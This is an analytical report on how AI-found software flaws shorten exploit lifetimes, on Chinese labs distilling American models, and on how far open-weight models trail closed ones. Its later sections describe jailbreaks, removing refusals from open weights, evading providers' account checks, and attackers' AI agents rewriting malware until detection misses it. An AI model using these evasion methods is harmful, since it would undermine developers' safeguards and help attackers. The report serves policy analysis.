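| Early September | All open-source findings, most of them not yet reported | 26,153 | 202 (0.8%) |
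| 9 November | All open-source findings, most of them not yet public | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |
| 30 November | Flaws that Anthropic identified in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The first row comes from Anthropic, the second from Garrity and the third from VulnCheck, where Garrity works. The last comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

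The rates below 1 percent understate how quickly maintainers work. In September, Anthropic listed only about 2,300 of its 26,153 findings as both reported to maintainers and still valid. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, or about 9 percent. Most of the delay came earlier, because people have to check each finding before reporting it. Anthropic calls this review the rate-limiting step.

The records are also unreliable. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. By then Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. VulnCheck counted 15 more fixes between September and November, compared with nearly 12,000 new findings, but some fixes may not have reached the ledger. Maintainers also patch some flaws without publishing an advisory. Even so, on the most favourable of these counts, about seven in eight of the flaws in question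 were still open at the end of November.

Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source projects fix theirs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster because the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them time to write patches.

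Even well-funded companies can struggle to patch bugs as fast as AI finds them. A ProPublica report, republished by Techdirt, gives details of a Microsoft meeting in May. Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April alone. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

These differences should affect how long exploits last. A state's exploits for Firefox or the iPhone are more at risk than its exploits for a small open-source library with two part-time maintainers. But large companies build such libraries into their own products, so a volunteer's delay in fixing a flaw can leave those products vulnerable even if the companies scan them every day.

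### Whether AI can write the patches

Green's timetable would be easier to believe if machines could repair flaws as fast as they find them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded competitions in this area for more than a decade, starting with the Cyber Grand Challenge for autonomous hacking systems. Healey (2026) recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that the eventual winner, Mayhem, found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in Debian, a version of Linux, and picked out 250 that were new. Mayhem needed a specialised supercomputer and a dedicated team.

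DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge rewarded repairing flaws as well as finding them. Team Atlanta won it in August 2025, at one of the Las Vegas security conferences that Goldman (2025) covered. Businesses now have tools that find flaws and propose fixes, but a person still has to check whether a patch works and whether it breaks anything else.

Work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited in The Hacker News, supports that caution by showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. Veracode found that roughly 44 percent of code generation tasks produced a security problem. That figure covers code in general, so the rate for patches may be lower, but patches go into software that people already rely on.

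A hasty patch may also leave variants of the flaw open. If AI leads software makers to issue many narrow fixes quickly, a state may be able to replace some of its lost exploits with ones that use those variants. But a careful maker could use the same AI model to look for variants before releasing the patch.

The patch must then reach the target, and AI has done less to speed this up. Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, said at a Google event in September 2025 that finding flaws was only part of the problem. Poorly maintained software came up at the event as the biggest future risk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025).

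### How often AI finds a flaw that someone already holds

AI makes rediscovery more likely partly because it lets more people find flaws. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites used. An add-on is an easier target than a phone, but a few years ago the reporter probably would not have found any flaw.

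The Glasswing records contain some direct signs of rediscovery. By September, someone had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity expected this to happen more often as Anthropic's unreported findings aged. By November, the ledger listed about 1,654 findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

The duplicates make up 4.4 percent of all 37,966 findings. If they are all among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic has made public, as they were in September, they make up about 23 percent of those. That 23 percent is close to the highest rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found, 21.9 percent for Android. But a duplicate may be a flaw that Anthropic's own scans reported twice, not one that another party rediscovered. The jump from two duplicates to 1,654 also probably reflects a late update of the records more than a sudden rise in duplicates.

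Even a weak scanner could shorten the life of an exploit if software makers used it often. For example, a maker might scan its code every three months, with each scan having an independent 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, which the maker then fixes. If the flaw is also subject to the ordinary losses in RAND's records, its mean life falls from 6.9 years to about 1.8.

Successive scans are unlikely to be independent, however, because a model that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again for the same reason. Suppose instead that the model can detect only half of the flaws that a state's exploits rely on, and that the maker soon fixes all of those. The state quickly loses half of its exploits, and the other half still last 6.9 years on average. The surviving exploits are safe from scans until a better model comes out, when the state may lose many of them within a few weeks.

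How long an exploit lasts depends partly on how the state found it. If the state used a widely available AI model, the software's makers and rival states can run the same model and will probably find many of the same flaws. Exploits that took an unusual method or a talented person to discover should last longer. A state could have a few durable exploits and many that must be replaced every few months, in which case the average lifespan would not describe either group well.

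Kashfi's point about unreported bugs complicates this further, because a rival that finds the same flaw with AI and keeps it secret does not shorten the life of the first state's exploit. If most flaws found with AI stay private, measures based on public disclosure will underestimate how often two parties know of the same flaw.

A large backlog of unreported flaws is also a target for theft. In November, Anthropic had about 30,600 unpublished findings. Many will turn out to be false or trivial, but anyone who stole the list would have a head start in looking for the real, serious flaws.

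### How patches become exploits

The fourth effect helps attackers who hold no zero-days. A patch reveals that a flaw existed and roughly where it was. Turning that information into an exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Healey reports that Mythos, given known vulnerabilities, produced a full exploit chain and eight distinct exploits within a few hours, for well under $20,000.

A rumour that a product has an unpatched flaw may sometimes be enough for others to find it, because they can direct a model at that product instead of searching everything. A maker that warns its customers before it has a patch, or a company that boasts of an exploit without publishing the details, may therefore give away more than it used to.

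Healey writes that the time between disclosure and the first confirmed exploitation has fallen from 10 months to 3 hours in five years, while organisations take an average of 243 days to patch. The 3-hour figure matches the Zero Day Clock's mean for July, which is unreliable, and the 243-day average is far longer than Qualys's 9-day median for flaws under attack. The gap between attackers and defenders is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large.

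This effect makes new exploits easier to get but less exclusive. A state that can turn any patch into an exploit on the day the patch is released hardly needs to store exploits for badly maintained targets, because it can wait for the next patch. But criminals can do the same, and when many of them break into a network, its owner is more likely to notice and find the state's spies too.

Faster exploitation also puts pressure on disclosure rules. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic plans to give makers 30 days for high and critical flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes. A shorter deadline makes sense if others are likely to find the flaw within weeks, but it will do harm if the maker can't write a patch in time, because publication would alert attackers to a flaw that is still open.

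### Healey's forecast of a dangerous interval

Healey expects cybersecurity to get worse before it gets better. He compares the near future to the early 2000s, when a new worm spread through much of the internet every few months. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm scanned over 90 percent of the internet within ten minutes of its release. The attackers behind these worms needed little skill at deception because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Healey thinks AI will bring back these conditions while defenders struggle to patch tens of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities.

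Healey borrows Joyce's image of a cleansing forest fire to describe what may follow. Once people have found and fixed the old flaws, attackers would again have to rely on stealth and deception. Anthropic also expects a safer world eventually, but warns of new risks in the "interim period", while flaws are "rapidly discovered and slowly patched". Green and Healey largely agree that software may eventually become safe, but they differ over how soon and for whom, and Healey regards that outcome as speculative.

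Healey thinks the benefits will go first to the "security one percent", the organisations with enough money and skill, and to customers of the big AI companies and platforms. Governments outside the United States and China may dislike depending on American or Chinese companies for their defence. Factory equipment, medical devices, satellites, weapons systems and home routers will mostly be left out, and many of these interest intelligence agencies. An agency could therefore be unable to break into new phones and still have plenty of other ways to collect secrets, which supports Moussouris's prediction.

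Microsoft carried out a large clean-up after the worms of the early 2000s. It stopped developing new Windows features for two months and retrained 8,500 employees to write safer software. Healey credits this with reducing vulnerability across the system. But in RAND's records, which run to 2016, exploit developers attacked Microsoft's products more than anyone else's. Skilled attackers carried on after the clean-up stopped the worms. AI can search far more thoroughly than retrained employees could, so this precedent justifies only caution about Green's two years.

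Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, also expects a longer wait. TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) reports that he knew in October of more severe flaws in critical software that were not yet public. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks, so it benefits if customers believe him, but it also took part in Glasswing and found 2,000 bugs in its own systems.

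Programmers also keep adding flaws, and AI now helps them write code faster. Suppose that they add *b* usable flaws a year to a product, and that each flaw already there has a constant yearly rate *f* of being found and fixed. The number left settles at

N = b / f.

If AI makes finding and fixing flaws ten times faster, and programmers add them at the same rate, a tenth as many remain. If programmers also add flaws ten times as fast, the number does not change. Green's prediction should therefore be most accurate for software that changes slowly or that its maker scans before release, such as the core of a phone's operating system, and least accurate for new applications that a small company writes with AI and never checks.

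### What the flood means for the equities process

The American process for deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw assumes that flaws arrive at a pace officials can manage. Daniel, a former White House official, published the 2014 list of questions for these decisions. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) propose moving beyond the process, arguing that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities demands changes to how the government retains flaws for offensive operations.

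The most obvious strain is the workload. If agencies find ten times as many flaws with AI, either experts from several departments will have to judge each one, or the government will need general rules that settle most cases without a meeting.

One of Daniel's original questions was how likely someone else was to find the flaw. If AI cut the mean life to 0.69 years, half the flaws an agency keeps would become public in less than six months, so an annual review would come too late for many of them.

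When exploits have shorter lives, an agency that discloses a flaw gives up months of access instead of years, but disclosure also does less good because the maker would soon have learned of the flaw anyway. The choice depends more on who is likely to find the flaw next. If it is the maker, the agency can use the flaw briefly and lose little by waiting to disclose it, but if it is a rival or a criminal, a few months of secrecy could do serious harm. AI makes discovery by either side more likely, so the case for disclosure is strongest for flaws in products that many Americans use and that their makers rarely scan.

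The government could also run a public model against the same product before deciding whether to disclose the flaw. If the model finds the flaw, others can too, and officials should probably disclose it. If the model doesn't find it, they have reason to think the flaw will last longer, but only until the next model comes out. The test would give officials evidence they lacked in 2014, when they had to guess.

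### What would settle the dispute

Repeated scans of the same code would be the best test of whether flaws are running out. Researchers would need to keep three things apart:

| What they scan | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The same code, again, with the same model | How soon this model stops finding flaws |
| The same code with a stronger model | How much the earlier model missed |
| Each new release with the same model | How fast programmers add flaws |

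Suppose a model scans unchanged code three times and finds 200, 60 and then 18 flaws. If a stronger model then found only five more, Green's prediction would seem to hold for that product. If it found another 300, the third count was low only because the first model had reached its limit. Mozilla's experience so far looks more like the second case, but it involves only two models, and the makers have had less than a year to work through what the better one found.

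Comparing the flaws that two different models find could also help estimate how many remain, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If each model finds 100 flaws and 80 are the same, the estimated total is 125. If only ten are the same, it is 1,000. Models trained on similar data probably miss similar flaws, so the true total would be higher than the estimate.

Neither test would show whether the remaining flaws are the kind that states use. To find out, researchers could give a current model old versions of software that real attackers broke into, such as the iOS versions exploited in Triangulation, and count how many of the exploited flaws it finds. They would have to make sure that the model's training data did not include descriptions of those flaws. Intelligence agencies can run a better test on their own secret stock of flaws, but they are unlikely to publish the result.

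Kashfi's claim is the hardest to check, because nobody can count bugs that their finders keep to themselves. Agencies and companies that catch attackers using zero-days could partly test it by recording whether defenders had already found the same flaws with AI. If they often had, attackers and defenders would be finding much the same flaws, and the defenders' fixes would be making attackers' exploits useless. If they rarely had, the tens of thousands of flaws found with AI would have done little to shrink the arsenals.

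Green's prediction can be checked in August 2028. If he is right, by then researchers should be catching few new remote attacks on up-to-date phones and browsers, brokers should be offering far more for such exploits, and governments should be asking for backdoors again. Each sign could have another cause. Detected attacks could fall because attackers were hiding better, and prices were already rising for years before AI could find flaws. But all three signs, together with scans that no longer found new flaws, would be strong evidence that he was right.

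## Why AI capabilities spread instead of expiring

Suppose Green is right, and software makers soon fix nearly every flaw that a state has found with an AI model. The state would lose its exploits, but it would still have the model and could use it the next day to look for flaws in other software.

An exploit stops working once the product's maker patches the flaw it depends on. A model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, which the holder keeps on its own computers. A rival who learns that the model exists, or even exactly how it works, cannot disable it with a patch. The rival can defend its own systems better, try to cut off the holder's supply of chips, or build a similar model.

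Disclosing an AI capability makes it easier for others to build, sometimes merely by showing that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that solved much harder problems than earlier ones by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and gave few details of the training, but other laboratories now knew that the approach was worth funding. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training such a model.

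Methods spread too. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to run attacks with little human help. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same method among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI, which supply much of the software such an attack needs besides the model. Some attackers may have come up with the method independently, though, since it is a fairly obvious way to use an agent.

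A rival can also train its own model on the answers that the first one gives. The same event therefore has very different results for an exploit and for a model:

| Event | Result for an exploit | Result for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A rival learns that it exists | The rival can look for the flaw and have it fixed | The rival can try to build a similar model |
| A rival records it in use | The rival can identify the flaw, or copy the exploit | The rival can train a model on the recorded answers |
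| Someone publishes a copy | It stops working wherever owners install the patch | It works for anyone with the computers to run it |

Leaked exploits also spread, as EternalBlue did, but software vendors can use a leak to identify and patch the flaw, whereas no one can issue a patch that disables every copy of a published AI model.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one that needed less computing power to run. Because they owned both models, they could see the exact probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible output.

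A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. After "The firewall blocked the", a teacher might give 90 percent to "connection", 9 percent to "request" and 1 percent to "parcel". Ordinary training text shows the student only the word that the writer happened to use. The teacher's probabilities also show that "request" would have been reasonable and "parcel" odd. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for word *i*, its probability is

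pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it to 2 changes the three probabilities to about 70, 22 and 7 percent, which makes the less likely words count for more in training. The student calculates its own probabilities, qᵢ, in the same way, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

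Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation. After they corrected a setting that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

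A company that uses a rival's public service usually gets only text. The loss is then

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt and yₜ is the word at position *t* in the teacher's answer. The student learns from one chosen word at each position instead of the whole set of probabilities. If the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, a very large number of answers would in the end teach the same thing, but a word with a probability of 1 percent turns up only about once in 100 tries. Text has an advantage of its own, however, because a long answer can show every step of a solution.

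A laboratory that wants its model to get better at finding flaws in code can gather thousands of programs, write a prompt for each, and send them to the teacher model with a request to explain its reasoning. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as one reporting an overflow that does not crash the program. Then it trains its own model on the remaining prompts and answers and tests it on new code. If the model still misses one kind of flaw, the laboratory collects more examples of it.

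Projects that train one AI model on another's answers can be quite small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a laboratory pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

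The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes highly graded attempts more likely. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could be used in this kind of training. A student trained this way can reach solutions that the teacher never wrote, but it also learns to produce any answers that the teacher wrongly grades highly.

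### What the student still needs

Distillation adds to what a model has already learned from other data. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek first trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many. The exchanges could be several times longer than assumed here, but a model trained on them would still have to learn most of its language and programming from other data.

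A laboratory can train this base model itself or download somebody else's. The Shanghai researchers started from Alibaba's open-weight model, so they needed only enough computing power for the last stage of training. One company's release can serve as the base for many student models.

Larger distillation efforts need far more computing power. Anthropic, which has long supported American restrictions on selling chips to China, argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them because laboratories need advanced chips to distil at scale. AsiaOne notes that distillation could undercut the restrictions by letting Chinese developers draw on abilities that their American rivals have already built. Both could be right, because a shortage of chips limits how much a laboratory can distil, but distillation lets it get more out of the chips it has.

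A student also needs further training to overtake its teacher, since perfect imitation would only make it equal. MiniMax, one of the three laboratories, was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model, which suggests that it had more to gain from a stronger teacher than from more of the old one's answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

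### Whether imitation copies ability or style

Early attempts to imitate proprietary models had discouraging results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of skills that the training answers did not cover heavily, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They copied its confident, well-organised style but got the facts wrong. Starting from a better base model helped more than training on more ChatGPT answers.

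DeepSeek's results in January 2025 were much more encouraging. The company used R1, its new reasoning model, to help produce about 800,000 examples, and trained six smaller open models on them. It tested them on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
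| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% |

Each answer on this test is a single number, so a confident style earns no points. The competition has only 30 problems, and a longer run of reinforcement learning might have scored above 47 percent, but the student had clearly learned more from R1 than its style.

The base models were stronger than in 2023, the examples now included long worked solutions, and DeepSeek had filtered out wrong answers. Both studies found that imitation works best for skills that the examples cover well. This is a serious limit for a company that wants a rival to ChatGPT, but it matters less to an intelligence agency that only wants a model to find flaws in firewalls.

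DeepSeek also had free access to R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies rarely show outsiders the full reasoning of their models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. An explanation written afterwards may differ from how the model reached its answer, but it can still be useful for training another model if the steps are correct.

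### The campaigns that American companies report

Three American companies reported large-scale distillation in February 2026. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and using new methods to hide it. Google Cloud described more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign while it was under way and reduced its risk of success.

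Anthropic gave the most detail. In June it added a fourth laboratory in a letter to lawmakers, which Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, summarises:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |

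Alibaba's exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged at most 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories buy it through middlemen. Uren describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers, payment services and false identity documents, and sometimes recruits people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Its customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some resellers charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. A laboratory can therefore obtain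 Claude's answers without sending any prompts itself, and Anthropic would see only ordinary use.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. It did explain how it identified them. For instance, the data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. Reuters provides separate evidence that the practice is common, drawn largely from the Chinese researchers' own papers and patents. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a similar review of more than 80 papers and patents, in which Reuters found military researchers training Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These documents do not show who used fraudulent accounts.

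### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns, the evasion of American companies' rules, and what they call extraction of restricted abilities. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

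Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Most of the others also appeared after the first version of R1, so they could have helped only with later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. None of this disproves the main charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

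China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. The ministry, which had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li add that the agencies published no evidence.

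The two governments disagree more about when distillation is permitted than about the technique itself. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. AsiaOne reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

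### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, takes a middle position, arguing that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

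R1 has been at the centre of this argument since its release. Mahmood, in written testimony for a congressional hearing, said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web. Anthropic attributed fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to any of the other three laboratories, and the total was less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the Shanghai project shows that a few thousand well-chosen answers can be useful.

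The size of the gap is uncertain. In a White House memo reported by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the technology adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled products can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks. His warning is similar to the 2023 finding about style. If distilled models only appear to match their teachers, distillation explains part of the apparent catch-up but less of the real catch-up.

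To settle how much distillation contributed, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and publish both results. DeepSeek's comparison on the AIME comes closest, but it used DeepSeek's own R1 as the teacher. Distillation probably explains much of the improvement in coding and the use of software tools, which three of the four laboratories Anthropic named are known to have targeted or are said to have distilled. It probably explains less of the general knowledge in the base models. The agencies' published evidence does not justify calling distillation the core of everything these companies do.

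Even on the lowest of these estimates, some ability moved from one company to another, and the first company's model worked as well as before.

### Access that can end, and weights that nobody can recall

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Like an exploit, it can expire because it depends on a weakness in a system that someone else controls. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and the change reaches every user at once. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working on every existing copy, and anyone running a copy can also train the refusals away.

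Access to a hosted model can end just as suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

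Customers who relied on these models lost an ability overnight, much as a spy agency does when a vendor patches a flaw it exploits. Healey cites the shutdown, which lasted about two weeks, as a sign that politics can disrupt AI-based cyber defence. But Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore the service as soon as the government allowed it. Anyone who had saved the models' answers could also keep training on them during the shutdown.

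Uren thinks the order probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it stopped everyone from using the models. If the later accusations are true, it did not stop distillation for long. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had used Fable 5's outputs in its own model. Anthropic also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model in its September report.

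Released weights are different because the developer no longer controls the copies. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence for future users, but the files on other people's computers keep working. An old model falls behind newer ones and its knowledge of software goes out of date, but it can still do everything it could do on the day of its release.

Distillation can copy some of a hosted model's capabilities into weights that nobody can recall. Suppose a laboratory collects answers from a hosted model for six weeks before the owner closes its accounts, then trains a student model on them and publishes the weights. What the student learned is now available to everyone, even though the owner has ended the laboratory's access. Anthropic gives this as one reason for concern about distilled models, and adds that they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards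 against uses such as cyberattacks.

A model can also become less useful to attackers while its abilities stay the same. If software makers fix every flaw the model can find in their code, an attacker gains nothing by running it on that code. As with an old exploit, the loss depends on the target. The same model might still find many flaws in a factory controller whose maker has never scanned the code.

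Attackers can already use lasting AI capabilities to replace perishable tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, apparently the one known as Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude to maintain its malware. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected each program, and rewrote and retested any that were caught until they passed. Detection had once forced such groups to spend time and money on new tools, but this group could replace them with little of either. Anthropic could disrupt the group's work because the group was using a hosted model. It could not have done so if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

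## How fast leads in AI and in cyber operations decay

People using an AI model can lose their lead even if the model stays as good at finding flaws as it was when it was announced. Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, scores 165 on a cybersecurity index compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By October, two newer models scored 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

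A model's absolute ability is what it can do, and its relative advantage is how much more it can do than a rival's best model. A patch destroys an exploit's absolute ability to get into the updated system, while a rival's new model reduces only the existing model's relative advantage.

A software maker needs an advantage over attackers to find its flaws before they do, but an attacker often needs only a model that is good enough. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that scores 160 on the same index. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and built working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

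### Measuring a lead in months

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date *D*, and the first closed model (one whose weights are private) to score at least as high came out on date *T*. The lag is

lag = D − T.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

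A developer's lag is lowest on the day it releases a model and grows until the next release. If it releases a model every four months and each is two months behind at release, its lag ranges from two to six months and averages four.

The formula can also understate how far an open-weight model lags after a big jump in closed models. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January and a new one scores 340 in June. An open-weight model that scores 305 in August counts as two months behind, because the June model was the first to reach 305. Yet it barely beats the January model, which is seven months old by then.

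A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the gap in scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

### Recent estimates

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index uses only security tests, and some models' scores come from just a few of them.

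The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, estimates a model's ability based on which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are for other models. An extra 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would instead solve it about 91 percent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

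The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on The Last Ones. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

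| Date | Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available | General | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
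| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

All the named models except Ergo are Chinese, so the table is also a rough guide to China's lag. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind Kimi.

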